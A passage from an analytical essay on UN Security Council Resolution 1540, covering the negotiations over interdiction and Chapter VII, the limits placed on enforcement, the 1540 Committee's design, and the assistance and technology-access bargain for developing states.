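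Other developing states raised broader concerns about Chapter VII. Indonesia's delegate did not mention interdiction, but he was concerned about Chapter VII and wanted coercion only as a last resort and by consensus. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement that afternoon in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), also did not mention interdiction. Its delegate argued that the Council could reach its aim without Chapter VII and asked for clearer definitions. The Movement had met the sponsors on 6 April, two weeks after the word was removed, so its members had less reason to attack it. Their silence makes it hard to judge how strongly they would have resisted the earlier text, but it does suggest that the deletion took the subject off the agenda for most of them without drawing critical speeches or losing votes.

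### Two readings of paragraph 10

Within an hour of the UN Security Council's vote on 28 April, the American delegate told the Council that the resolution called for cooperative action to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" illicit trafficking. Of these verbs, only "prevent" appears in paragraph 10. "Stop" and "impede" both appear in the Initiative's principles, and "intercept" means much the same as the word China had removed. The delegate also called the Initiative valuable, said he was pleased that so many states were working with his country "to interdict shipments", and hoped that all states would join.

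He was careful, however, not to claim that the resolution gave anyone a new right to board a ship. He claimed that the Initiative was a good example of what the Council had just asked for, and he invited states to cooperate in ways "consistent with national and international legal authorities". Six days earlier, he had said that the draft was not about enforcement.

China's delegate said that states must pursue non-proliferation "by peaceful means" and in strict compliance with international law, and settle their differences through dialogue. He also wanted developing countries to keep their right to peaceful dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Pakistan's delegate said that only the first five paragraphs, which begin with the word "decides", created binding duties. On his reading, paragraph 10 imposed no obligations. Germany's ambassador said that the resolution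 did not provide for unilateral enforcement.

China had the better case on the narrow legal question. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call paragraph 10 the "only legacy" of the interdiction language and conclude that it authorises no forcible action, because it is not a decision and requires states to respect international law. Persbo and Davis agree that it gives the Initiative's participants no authority to seize cargoes on the high seas. They add that it might make some interdictions easier to agree by reinforcing the message that this traffic is illegal. The International Court of Justice said in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo that interpreting a resolution may require it to analyse what Council members said when they adopted it. China's statement of 22 April is therefore useful evidence, and the American speech of 28 April does little to weaken it, because the speech claimed no new power.

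The United States gained more from the rest of the resolution than from paragraph 10. A coastal state can usually stop a foreign ship in its territorial waters if its law makes trade in such weapons a crime, and in the contiguous zone, the next band of sea, if the cargo breaks its customs laws. Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540 require every state to pass laws and export controls of this kind. China's deletion left these requirements in place, and as states met them, the Initiative would be able to operate lawfully in more places.

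### How each side used the paragraph later

China stayed out of the Initiative. In September 2005, UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005) reported that Zhang Yan, the foreign ministry's senior arms control official, still cited concerns about the legality of interdictions. The ministry's account of Resolution 1540, updated in 2024, praises the resolution and describes domestic controls, export controls, national reports and the training courses China has held for other Asian and Pacific states. It does not mention interdiction or paragraph 10.

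In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council imposed sanctions on the country in Resolution 1718. The new resolution repeated much of paragraph 10 of Resolution 1540, including the condition about international law and the phrase "cooperative action", which had replaced "interdict". It then added a request for inspections, with the words "including through inspection of cargo". John Bolton, by then the American ambassador, told the Council that these inspections would build on the work of the Proliferation Security Initiative. Wang Guangya, who had spoken for China in 2004, voted for the resolution but said that China did not approve of inspecting cargo to and from North Korea.

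Although that resolution concerned one country under sanctions, it did not authorise boarding ships without consent. The Council made this explicit in 2009 in Resolution 1874, which called on states to inspect suspect North Korean cargo on the high seas "with the consent of the flag State". The legal part of China's concession held for five years, even when the Council was angry and nearly united, but the political part lasted less than a day. Nothing in Resolution 1540 prevented the United States from presenting the Initiative as the Council's wish.

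### Boarding by consent

Supporters of interdiction had also been working on a treaty. The 1988 convention against unlawful acts at sea, which the International Maritime Organization oversees, covered crimes such as hijacking a ship. In October 2002 the organisation's legal committee discussed seven new offences, and Persbo and Davis count three that directly concerned weapons trafficking. The talks then seemed to stall. In 2004 Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst predicted that governments would accept boarding only with the flag state's consent or under a declaration the state had made in advance.

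The protocol that governments adopted in London in October 2005 makes it an offence to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by ship, with exceptions for some nuclear transfers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article 8*bis* lets one party ask another for permission to board a ship flying the other's flag, and forbids boarding without express authorisation. A state may choose to declare in advance that other parties can board its ships if it does not answer within four hours, or that they can always board. The protocol entered into force in 2010 and binds only the states that join it. It gave the supporters of interdiction a procedure for boarding, but no right to board when the flag state refuses.

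In June 2008 the Council did authorise states to act at sea, against pirates. Resolution 1816 allowed navies to enter Somalia's territorial waters and use "all necessary means" there, the usual wording for authorising force. The permission lasted six months and covered only states that were cooperating with Somalia's transitional government and that the government had named to the UN Secretary-General. Paragraph 9 records that the government had consented by letter. The paragraph also limits the authorisation to Somalia, preserves states' rights under the law of the sea everywhere else, and states that the resolution "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law".

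Indonesia had particular reason to want that clause, because it lies along the Strait of Malacca, where piracy was also common, and it did not want foreign navies to claim a similar right in its waters. It was an elected member of the Council that year, and before the vote its delegate insisted that the resolution respect the Convention on the Law of the Sea, deal only with Somalia and create no basis for new customary law. Viet Nam and Libya also stressed its narrow scope. All fifteen members voted in favour.

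The Council first gave permission for six months, but kept renewing it for almost fourteen years, until it lapsed in March 2022. Each renewal needed a fresh vote and Somali consent, and the limits stayed in the text. If anyone cited Somalia as a precedent for Malacca, Indonesia could point to a numbered paragraph. After 2004, China had only the general condition in paragraph 10 of Resolution 1540 and its own speech about the removal of the word "interdiction". That was enough to defeat a claim of legal authority, but a government that also wants to stop others from invoking the Council's approval needs the limit written into the resolution.

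## The limits placed on enforcement of Resolution 1540

American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a new Security Council resolution authorising the invasion. Both governments relied instead on Resolution 678 (1990), in which the Council had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. They argued that Iraq's later breaches of its disarmament duties had revived that authority. They also cited Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. When the Council adopted it, the American ambassador said it contained no "hidden triggers", and Jeremy Greenstock, for Britain, said it contained no "automaticity".

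Thirteen months after the invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain were sponsoring another Chapter VII text on weapons of mass destruction and again assuring other states that it was not about force. The parallel with Iraq was inexact, because the draft of Resolution 1540 contained no authorisation of force that anyone could later revive. But it could have served the same purpose as Resolution 1441, by creating a duty that a powerful state might one day accuse a weaker one of breaching.

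### What governments feared from Chapter VII

Cuba's delegate told the UN Security Council on 22 April 2004 that some power might read the text as "a pre-authorization or a justification for the unilateral use of force". He was describing a danger to his own country, because American officials had accused Cuba of having a limited capacity to research biological weapons, which it denied. Iran's delegate said the state of international affairs had shown that no one should leave the follow-up of such a resolution to "the subjective interpretation of individual States". Switzerland worried about unilateral sanctions. Pakistan's delegate said the phrase "to combat by all means" could justify sanctions or force. He also argued that the Council could not use Chapter VII at all because the threat, though perhaps real, was not imminent.

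Nigeria's delegate told the UN Security Council that by invoking Chapter VII it seemed to be declaring itself ready to act against states that failed to comply. Nepal's delegate called the use of Chapter VII "completely incomprehensible" and warned the Council against becoming a world legislature, administration and court in one. Egypt said it was dangerous to apply Chapter VII to problems that governments could not control. A poor state with a long, unguarded border, for example, could breach the resolution without intending to.

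Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst answer the legal part of these fears by pointing out that Chapter VII by itself gives no state a right to use force. The Council must authorise force explicitly. The phrase that alarmed Pakistan remained in the preamble of the adopted text, but there it concerns terrorist acts, is qualified by the words "in accordance with the Charter", and repeats wording from Resolution 1373. The fear therefore had a weak legal basis, but it was politically reasonable because many governments had thought the law equally clear before the invasion of Iraq.

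### The attempts to drop or confine Chapter VII

Brazil's first preference was to leave Chapter VII out of the resolution. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that Article 25 already made the Council's decisions binding. Algeria agreed, as did Jordan and Malaysia that afternoon, with Malaysia speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement. The International Court of Justice had supported this view in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which held that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement decisions under Chapter VII. But several governments have disputed that part of the opinion, and a resolution based on Article 25 alone would have been open to argument about whether it was binding.

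The sponsors gave several reasons for invoking Chapter VII. Spain wanted the text to be "unequivocally legally binding" and thought it would be odd to drop Chapter VII when Resolution 1373 had used it. France said that Chapter VII recorded the existence of a threat to peace and showed resolve. The British delegate added that it would give governments more authority at home when they introduced tough controls. None of these reasons required a power to use force, so the sponsors and their critics disagreed less than their statements suggested.

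As a fallback, Brazil and Algeria proposed applying Chapter VII only to the first three operative paragraphs. Benin supported this, partly because it was uneasy about how the draft might affect claims of self-defence. Chile accepted Chapter VII but asked the Council to state in the resolution that carrying it out would not involve enforcement action. The sponsors would have given up little by agreeing to this if their public statements were sincere.

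The Council adopted neither proposal. The words "Acting under Chapter VII" appear before paragraph 1 and apply to everything after them. On 28 April none of the sponsors explained why they had left out Chile's sentence. They may have thought that ruling out enforcement in writing would tell governments they could safely ignore the resolution, or Washington may have wanted to keep that option. In its October 2006 sanctions on North Korea, the Council wrote that it was taking measures under Article 41, which does not cover armed force. It could have used the same words in 2004, which would have kept the resolution binding and eased most of the fear.

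### The limits the sponsors wrote down

Brazil and Algeria did get a weak version of their fallback. The draft of 15 April put the committee in paragraph 9 and the clause protecting existing treaties in paragraph 11. In the Security Council's adopted text they are paragraphs 4 and 5, which completes the block of binding paragraphs that Pakistan had asked for. Pakistan's delegate said the grouping's purpose was "presentational", and moving a paragraph does not change whether it is binding. But the new arrangement makes it harder for a government to present a request in the later paragraphs as binding.

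Paragraph 2 lets states write their own laws, which also makes a breach difficult to prove, because an accuser cannot point to a particular law that the other state should have passed. This freedom covers only the means, so states must still enforce "effective" laws, and paragraph 3 requires criminal or civil penalties for breaking export controls. After the vote, the British ambassador told the Security Council that these duties applied to permanent members and everyone else "without favour".

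In paragraph 5 the Council decided that nobody may interpret the resolution's obligations as conflicting with the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. It gave the same protection to the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verify compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties. This is a real limit, because Chapter VII decisions normally override other treaties and the Council gave up that priority for three of them. But the clause protects only parties, so it gave India and Pakistan no protection in relation to the nuclear treaty, which they had not joined. It also covers only "the obligations set forth in this resolution", so it would not restrain the Council in a later one.

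The footnote definitions also limit enforcement, though less obviously. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that Council decisions rarely define their terms and that negotiators argued over the content of these definitions and how to include them. Earlier drafts covered means of delivery "intended" for use with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the adopted text covers only unmanned systems "specially designed" for that use. A claim about design is harder to make on thin evidence than a claim about intention, because engineers can examine the system. The change also protected ordinary trade in drones and missiles.

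Pakistan had asked who would judge what a missile was designed for, but the footnote does not specify this. It also does not resolve Pakistan's objection to "related materials". The definition includes items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which could include lists drawn up by supplier groups that most states have never been invited to join. However, the footnote limits all three definitions to "the purpose of this resolution only", so they do not automatically apply in other disputes.

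### The design of the 1540 Committee

Pakistan wanted no committee. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that some governments had circulated informal papers implying that the committee could harass countries and demand to know "why they are not parties to the NPT" (the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty). Indonesia thought the UN Secretariat could do the committee's work. Japan wanted a much stronger committee, with experts to advise governments on how to correct "specific, concrete violations". India asked for seats on the committee for capable states outside the Council.

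The Council created a committee of its own fifteen members, which may call on outside expertise and must report to the Council on how states are implementing the resolution. The committee has no power to inspect, impose penalties or declare a state in breach, and it depends on states' goodwill even for information. Paragraph 4 opens with "decides" but only "calls upon" states to send national reports within six months. Under Resolution 1373, the Council had asked for reports within ninety days and set no end date for the committee that received them.

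The sponsors also promised that the committee would work by consensus, which would let any one member block a finding against a state. France told the UN Security Council after the vote that this was "States' best guarantee" of dispassionate implementation. Council committees normally work by consensus, but Resolution 1540 does not mention it. A government also benefits most from the guarantee while it sits on the committee, and Pakistan's term on the Council ended in December 2004, eight months after the vote.

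States still disagreed about what the committee should do with the reports. Pakistan understood that the committee would "merely collate and submit" them, while Russia expected it to analyse them and Britain wanted it to compare experience and identify best practice. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst doubted that the final wording had settled the matter. They suggested that the new committee could do as Greenstock had done on terrorism, matching governments with advisers rather than condemning them.

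The committee's longer term of up to two years satisfied governments with opposite aims. Chile and Britain wanted two years because parliaments need time to legislate, while Algeria wanted a fixed end so that the committee would not become permanent. Germany hoped that after two years both the committee and the resolution would have "fulfilled their task". But the Security Council set an end date only for the committee, not for the duties in the resolution's first three paragraphs, a mismatch South Korea's delegate had warned against. When the two years ran out, the Council would have to renew the committee, as it later did, or leave permanent duties with nobody monitoring them.

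### What the sponsors only said

The British delegate gave the clearest spoken assurance on 22 April, when he told the UN Security Council that the draft did not authorise enforcement against states, or against non-state actors in another country's territory. He said, "Any enforcement action would require a new Council decision." Spain's delegate said the draft gave no "blank check", explicit or implicit, for coercion or force when a state failed to comply. France's delegate acknowledged "widespread misgivings" about Chapter VII and said that the committee would give states due process and that only the Council would take decisions.

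The American assurance was weaker. The delegate said that the draft was "not about enforcement", but he did not say that enforcement would need another vote. An assurance from the United States mattered more than one from any other government in the room. Russia, also a sponsor, did not address enforcement in either of its speeches.

The sponsors who had given these assurances did not repeat them after the vote. On 28 April the British ambassador stressed how binding the duties were, and the American delegate spoke about stopping shipments. Germany, which was not a sponsor, told the UN Security Council that any enforcement measures would need "specific further decisions" by the Council as a whole. The Philippines, by then a co-sponsor, again acknowledged the assurance on enforcement. So the fullest assurances concerned the draft of 15 April, and the record of assurances about the adopted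 text comes largely from two elected members, Germany and the Philippines.

### Why Pakistan voted yes

On 22 April, Pakistan's delegate complained to the UN Security Council about unwritten assurances, listing them and saying that the sponsors now seemed to be retracting some. Six days later he voted for the resolution. The table compares his list with the resolution's text.

| Assurance on Pakistan's list | Adopted text | Result |
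|---|---|---|
| The resolution concerns only proliferation by non-state actors | The preamble stresses terrorists and other non-state actors, but the controls in paragraph 3 apply to everyone who handles the materials | Partly written |
| The sponsors envisage no enforcement action, still less force | No such statement | Spoken only |
| States will carry out the resolution through national measures | Paragraph 2 refers to "national procedures" | Written |
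| The committee will only collate and submit reports, for a temporary period | The committee reports to the Council, for two years at most | Mostly written |
| States may still negotiate treaties on the subject | No such statement | Spoken only |

In his eight-point explanation of vote, he told the Security Council that the sponsors had revised the draft three times. He welcomed the freedom it left states over legislation, the protection from treaties Pakistan had not joined and the committee's narrower role. He read three paragraphs of the preamble as confining the whole resolution to terrorists and other non-state actors, a generous reading given how widely paragraph 3 applies. He did not mention force, his main worry a week earlier, either to claim that he had won a written limit on it or to repeat the complaint that there was none.

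He then said that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear "assets, materials and facilities", let alone inspections, and would share no information that harmed its security programmes. The resolution contained no such demand, so he could vote for it, and his refusal would already be on the record if the committee ever made one.

Pakistan probably had reasons beyond the revisions for changing its position. Voting against the resolution would not have stopped it and would have left Pakistan alone in opposing a text on nuclear smuggling soon after the Khan network came to light. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had also announced in March that the United States would make Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. The revisions gave Pakistan's delegate respectable reasons for a vote that his government may have wanted to cast anyway. They were still worth making, because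 without them he would have had to vote for a text he had just called unjustified.

### How much a spoken assurance weighs

No treaty sets rules for interpreting Security Council resolutions. The usual starting point is the Namibia opinion, in which the International Court of Justice said that interpreters should consider a resolution's terms, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and all the surrounding circumstances. In its 2010 Kosovo opinion, the Court also allowed for statements made at the time of adoption, later resolutions on the same subject and the later practice of states. Statements are therefore evidence of what the text means, but they cannot add a clause to it. They carry more weight when they come from sponsors, agree with one another and are not contradicted.

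By that test the British assurance is strong evidence. Spain and France supported it, Germany repeated it, and no Council member claimed at either meeting that the text authorised force. It is also consistent with the ordinary rule that the Council must authorise force expressly. If a later British government claimed the opposite, other states could quote its own delegate against it. In 1974 the Court held that French public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding on France, but that case adds only modest support because a statement about what a draft means is less obviously a promise.

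The weakness of the 2004 assurance is that the sponsors left it out of the resolution, and British lawyers had recently shown how a government could use such an omission. In March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament that if the Council had intended Resolution 1441 to require a further decision before force was used, the text would have said so. He read it as requiring the Council only to discuss Iraq's failures. In 2002 Greenstock had assured the Council that the matter would return to it "for discussion". The 2004 assurance was stronger because the delegate said "decision", but a government that adopted Goldsmith's reasoning could point out that this sentence, too, is missing from the resolution.

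Paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540 comes closest to providing for enforcement. In it, the UN Security Council "Expresses its intention" to monitor implementation closely and to take "further decisions which may be required to this end". Germany read this as a safeguard, since the whole Council would decide on any next step. Pakistan had feared that the draft version could lead to coercion and to the Council extending the resolution beyond non-state actors. Both readings are right, because the Council kept every power it already had and named no one else who could act.

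Other resolutions show wording the Council could have used instead. In Resolution 1373 it had expressed its determination to take "all necessary steps" to ensure full implementation, which is much more threatening than paragraph 11. In Resolution 1696 of July 2006, on Iran's nuclear programme, it underlined that "further decisions will be required" before any additional measures. This put almost exactly what Britain had promised in 2004 into an operative paragraph. Pakistan would have received most of what it had been asking for if paragraph 11 had said "will be required" in this way rather than "may be required". Paragraph 11 and the spoken assurances together make a good case that Resolution 1540 authorises no force, but with the 2006 wording there would have been no need to argue the point.

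### Acceptance against compliance

Supporters of the limits can point out that Brazil, Algeria and Pakistan all objected to Chapter VII but still voted for a Chapter VII resolution. India told the Council that it had noted the sponsors' assurance that they did not envisage force. The sponsors conceded little by giving this assurance. Any use of force would have needed a separate authorisation anyway, so the British delegate was mostly describing existing law. The sponsors conceded more in the written limits, which left no body able to tell a government that its laws were inadequate and must change.

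New Zealand argued against weak enforcement before the vote. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that if it was going to plug the gap, "it must be plugged tightly", because a loose text would give a false sense that the problem was solved. He also doubted that any Council resolution could provide proper verification. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst reached a similar view of the finished text, noting that if a state will not cooperate, the committee can only report to the Council and publicize the failure. They expected some states of proliferation concern to lack the will to comply. A permanent member friendly to such a state could veto further action.

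A tougher text would probably not have done much better. The Council could still sanction a determined offender by a separate vote, as it did with North Korea two years later. An automatic penalty in Resolution 1540 would have fallen mainly on governments that missed deadlines, often because they lacked staff or equipment, and the resolution would probably also have lost its unanimous vote. The stronger criticism is that the Council could have required reports instead of requesting them, or had experts judge whether a country's controls worked, without threatening anyone. Egypt's delegate had told the Council that many states would need technical, material or logistical support to comply. Those states needed help drafting laws and training border guards more than they needed a promise that nobody would punish them.

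## Assistance and access to technology under Resolution 1540

A government with no weapons programme, no nuclear industry and a small civil service gained little directly from Resolution 1540. The resolution legally required it to pass criminal laws, secure sensitive materials, police its borders and license exports, mostly to counter a danger that began elsewhere. In return, the sponsors offered such governments help from richer and more experienced states in writing the laws and running the controls, and an assurance that the controls would not cut them off from technology for peaceful use. The Council did not make either offer binding.

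Some states have few officials available to work on the resolution. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists the first contact person Haiti has named for it. He is a first secretary at Haiti's New York mission who also covers the Security Council and one of the General Assembly's main committees.

### What paragraph 7 promises

In paragraph 7 of Resolution 1540, the Council recognises that some states may need help and "invites States in a position to do so to offer assistance as appropriate" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The help is for states that lack laws, experience or resources, and it must be in response to "specific requests".

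Paragraph 7 invites states to offer assistance but does not require them to. Each donor decides whether it is in a position to help and what help is appropriate, and the paragraph sets no amount or deadline. States waiting for help must still meet all their obligations under paragraphs 2 and 3.

Governments had made a firmer bargain in 1990, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs of complying. They also stated in the treaty that those countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. The Security Council could not easily have copied this, because the UN Charter leaves the organisation's budget to the General Assembly. But the resolution's sponsors could have pledged their own money in the text and did not.

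Supporters of the draft endorsed assistance more strongly than paragraph 7 suggests. On 22 April 2004, Spain's delegate told the UN Security Council that technical assistance would be "an essential component" of the new committee's work. France's delegate listed help for states without resources among the assurances that should calm fears about Chapter VII.

Later resolutions gave the committee more to do but kept funding voluntary. In 2008 the Council urged the committee to strengthen its role in technical assistance. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council welcomed the committee's suggestion that states consider a voluntary fund. Since 2022, according to the 1540 Committee's *Funding and Financing of Assistance*, the Council "continues to encourage" contributions, including through a UN trust fund for disarmament work.

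### From request to delivery

A government that wants help must first choose between two kinds, according to a guide for officials from UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute. The committee and its experts directly support paperwork, such as a national report, a voluntary action plan or the request itself. For anything larger, such as drafting a law, buying detection equipment or training customs officers, the government needs an outside provider, and the committee acts as a "clearing house" between government and provider.

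The government then fills in a template describing the help it wants, the purpose, any related help it has already had, and the operative paragraph of the resolution to which the request relates. It can send the form to the committee's chair through its mission in New York, or put the request in a national report or action plan. The experts will help with the form if asked.

Next, the committee publishes the request on its website and passes it to possible providers. Under procedures adopted in 2010, it was supposed to do this within a week, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). Providers are governments and organisations that have volunteered, and they too complete a form, the 1540 Committee's *Voluntary assistance offer template* (2024). The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism has been a provider since 2019, according to its *Open briefing for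 Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025). A provider that takes up a request plans the project with the requesting government and carries it out. If no provider takes it up, the request stays pending.

The committee's members also control what its experts may do. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, explains that the experts' proposals need approval under a no-objection procedure, so one government can block them. The United States wants looser oversight, while Russia wants the experts under strict direction. In November 2025 the American delegate complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. In 2004 France presented the committee's consensus rule as a guarantee for states under scrutiny, but the rule also lets one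 member delay support for states that want it.

### The figures

Eloy Alfaro de Alba, the Panamanian ambassador who chaired the 1540 Committee in 2025, gave most of the recent figures in public statements. The committee's August *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reported 33 requests for matchmaking from 24 states. Its November *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Security Council* (2025) gave the number of new requests and offers.

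| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for an outside provider | 33, from 24 states | June 2025 |
| States asking the committee for direct help | 11 | August 2025 |
| New requests for an outside provider in 2024 | 4 | Full year |
| New requests of any kind in 2025 | 5 | November 2025 |
| Listed providers | 46 states and 20 organisations | November 2025 |
| Voluntary action plans | 48, from 39 states | November 2025 |
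| Experts in post | 6 of 9 | March 2026 |
| Requests matched or completed | No figure in the chair's statements | 2025 |
| Money in the trust fund | No figure in the chair's statements | 2025 |

In both briefings, the chair left out the two figures that would show whether the assistance system works. He also left them out of his opening statement to an October 2025 meeting for all UN members, though he described the committee's assistance work there at length (1540 Committee, 2025). Readers of these statements cannot tell how many of the 33 requests any provider has answered.

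Even the number of new requests is unclear. In August the chair said no request for matchmaking had arrived in 2025. But the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page lists requests from Benin and Guatemala, posted on 16 July. These may have been for direct support, or may have arrived the year before.

There are nominally two providers for every request, but a general offer to train border guards is not the same as a funded project in a particular country, and some offers may be out of date. In 2024 the committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers. By August 2025, two states and one organisation had done so. In June 2024, UNICRI counted 14 requests from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean.

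In its 2022 comprehensive review, the committee found significant progress in carrying out the resolution. That November the Council renewed the committee's mandate for ten years, but recognised that many states still needed help and told the committee to keep reviewing how well it matched requests for help with offers. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

### Costa Rica's action plan

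Costa Rica's recent work on Resolution 1540 shows how slowly help turns into controls, even in a well-organised country with willing partners.

In August 2025 the anti-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States led a first workshop on a national action plan. UNODA organised a second workshop, which Germany paid for, in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026. The foreign ministry coordinated the more than forty participants, who came from nearly twenty ministries and institutions. They worked on turning the priorities from the first workshop into measures for the plan. Afterwards the shipping company DHL explained how it screens its customers and cargo.

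The plan was still unfinished in June 2026. UNODA describes the process as nationally led and does not present it as a response to a formal request. Once the plan is complete, Costa Rica can use it to list its larger needs, such as equipment or help with a law, and the committee can then look for providers. After ten months and two workshops, Costa Rica may still be near the beginning of the procedure.

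Liberia is at an earlier stage, having last sent the committee a national report in 2013. At a workshop in Monrovia in April 2026, a UN official suggested that Liberia update the report and provided templates.

### Was the help thin, slow and shaped by donors?

The best support for the charge that assistance is slow comes from the committee's own papers. The 1540 Committee wrote in a background paper that its 2016 review recommended improvements "to bring about the prompt delivery of assistance". In November 2024 the committee revised its procedures again to speed up the sharing of requests and the delivery of help, so the first round of improvements probably hadn't worked.

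Much of the delay began in New York and had little to do with donors. Laura Navalta, who handles the committee's business at the British mission, told UNODA that six drafts of the committee's work programme failed to win agreement in 2025. Council members also appointed the committee's chair late in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 programme passed after a single draft, partly because the British had avoided anything likely to cause a dispute.

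Without the missing figures, it is harder to measure how thin the assistance is, but Council members have acknowledged the problem. In March 2026 several of them spoke of uneven capacities and limited access to technical assistance, particularly in developing countries. The same month, UN officials and regional coordinators met to discuss sharing costs in what UNODA called an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". UNODA was also looking for partners for three projects of its own, including one for small island states, which are among those with the fewest officials to spare, and one to build an artificial intelligence tool to help officials identify controlled goods.

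The claim that donors shape the help is partly right. At the March meeting, participants discussed fitting proposals to "stakeholder priorities" and showing measurable results to keep donors interested. Export controls dominated the calendar in the first half of 2026, with a seminar in Tokyo, two forums in Manila, a European Union coordination meeting and a German-led conference in Albania. The committee's first technical guide also covered export controls. Industrial countries have an interest in export controls abroad because they help stop these countries' own products from being diverted. A state that most urgently needs help securing a laboratory may find fewer offers.

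But export controls are also one of the binding duties in paragraph 3, so donors who pay for them are helping states do what the Council ordered. Not all the providers are rich countries. India trained more than twenty officials from nine Asian and African countries in February 2026, the second course of its kind. Uganda hosted a regional course on chemical transfers the following month.

The committee replies to its critics that it can only match requests with offers, and that it also does what it can directly. It visited four states between October 2024 and October 2025 to help with action plans, and it has resumed training for national contact officials after a gap during the pandemic. It can also point out that few states ask for help. Council members add that the main responsibility lies with national governments. The 2016 background paper suggests another explanation, that requests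 may be too vague for providers to act on, since it set the committee the task of helping states to prepare "well-developed assistance requests".

This is a fair defence of the committee but a weaker defence of the bargain. A government that lacks the staff to write a law may also lack the staff to write a good request for help, so a low number of requests is poor evidence that states need little help. The committee has tried to solve this by helping states with the request form. That would be easier if the three vacant expert posts were filled and no single member could veto the experts' travel.

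### Access to technology for peaceful use

The larger worry for several developing countries was that the new controls would make ordinary equipment harder to buy. Many goods have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can make vaccines or grow a pathogen, and a precise machine tool can shape parts for a pump or a centrifuge.

At the open debate in April 2004, Algeria's delegate told the UN Security Council that the resolution must "unambiguously reaffirm the legitimate right of States" to use nuclear materials and technologies peacefully. China's delegate wanted a broader guarantee that all countries, including developing ones, could use and share dual-use science and products for peaceful purposes.

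The adopted text of Resolution 1540 contains no right of access to technology. The preamble says that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes". The same sentence adds that peaceful goals should not be used as "a cover for proliferation", which gives a supplier a reason to refuse a sale. In paragraph 8 the Council calls on states to keep working through the treaty bodies, partly to promote peaceful cooperation, but this is a request. If a supplier refuses to sell, the buyer cannot appeal to the 1540 Committee.

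The Council did use the word "right" in Resolution 1887 of 2009, when it underlined that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In the next paragraph it called for stricter national controls on exports of sensitive nuclear technology, but it did not explain how a supplier should weigh that right against those controls.

China took the question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. It expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, urged states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution, and more than fifty voted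 against. The Assembly adopted a follow-up, also non-binding, in 2022, again over the opposition of most Western governments.

China argued that a few governments used non-proliferation as a pretext for holding back other countries' development. It also objected that small groups of suppliers wrote the lists of controlled goods without involving the countries that had to buy those goods. Western governments answered that controls make trade possible, because a company will sell sensitive equipment more readily if it trusts the buyer's government to prevent resale. They said the treaty bodies already dealt with peaceful cooperation, and they suspected China of trying to weaken the supplier groups.

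Both sides had interests beyond the principle. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies such as Huawei. China had itself joined in 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for nuclear exports, but a similar group for missile technology had not admitted it.

Developing countries did not support China as a bloc either. They make up well over half of the Assembly, so many of them must have abstained, stayed away or voted against. Some belong to the supplier groups. When Brazil's delegate criticised the draft of Resolution 1540 in 2004, he also mentioned his country's membership of both the nuclear and the missile group. In May 2026 Argentina's deputy ambassador, whose country was chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group, defended such groups at a German event in New York as a source of transparent and fair trade controls.

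China's complaint about procedure is the stronger part of its case, because most buyers have no say over the lists. Its resolutions did not show how often suppliers refuse legitimate civilian sales, so it is hard to judge how much the controls have hindered development.

### Acceptance or only capacity?

Most of the evidence about assistance concerns capacity. The committee counts workshops, action plans and contact officials, but these counts do not show whether a government has changed its mind about the Council's right to legislate. All fifteen Council members praised the resolution in March 2026, but they included donors and states that had never asked for help.

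Benin's request is slightly better evidence. As a Council member in 2004, Benin wanted Chapter VII to apply only to the resolution's first three paragraphs. By 2025 it was asking the committee for help in carrying the resolution out. In asking, it was treating the duties as work to be done, whatever it thought of their origin, though it may also have simply wanted the training or equipment.

India changed more visibly. In 2004 it refused to accept norms prescribed from outside, and it now trains other countries' officials to meet them. Assistance cannot explain this change, because India has been the one providing it. Access to technology may explain part of it. In 2005, as part of a deal on civilian nuclear cooperation, India promised the United States that it would tighten its export controls. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from a ban on most nuclear trade with countries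 outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India bargained for that access directly with the suppliers, and few of the states that have asked the committee for assistance have anything like its leverage.

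## What states did after Resolution 1540 was adopted

In both Resolution 1373 and Resolution 1540, the Council asked every state for a written report on what it had done to comply. The reports allow a rough comparison, because the Council adopted Resolution 1373 quickly and without an open debate, while the sponsors of Resolution 1540 discussed it with other governments for weeks. States responded much more slowly to Resolution 1540, the opposite of what would be expected if consultation made governments readier to comply.

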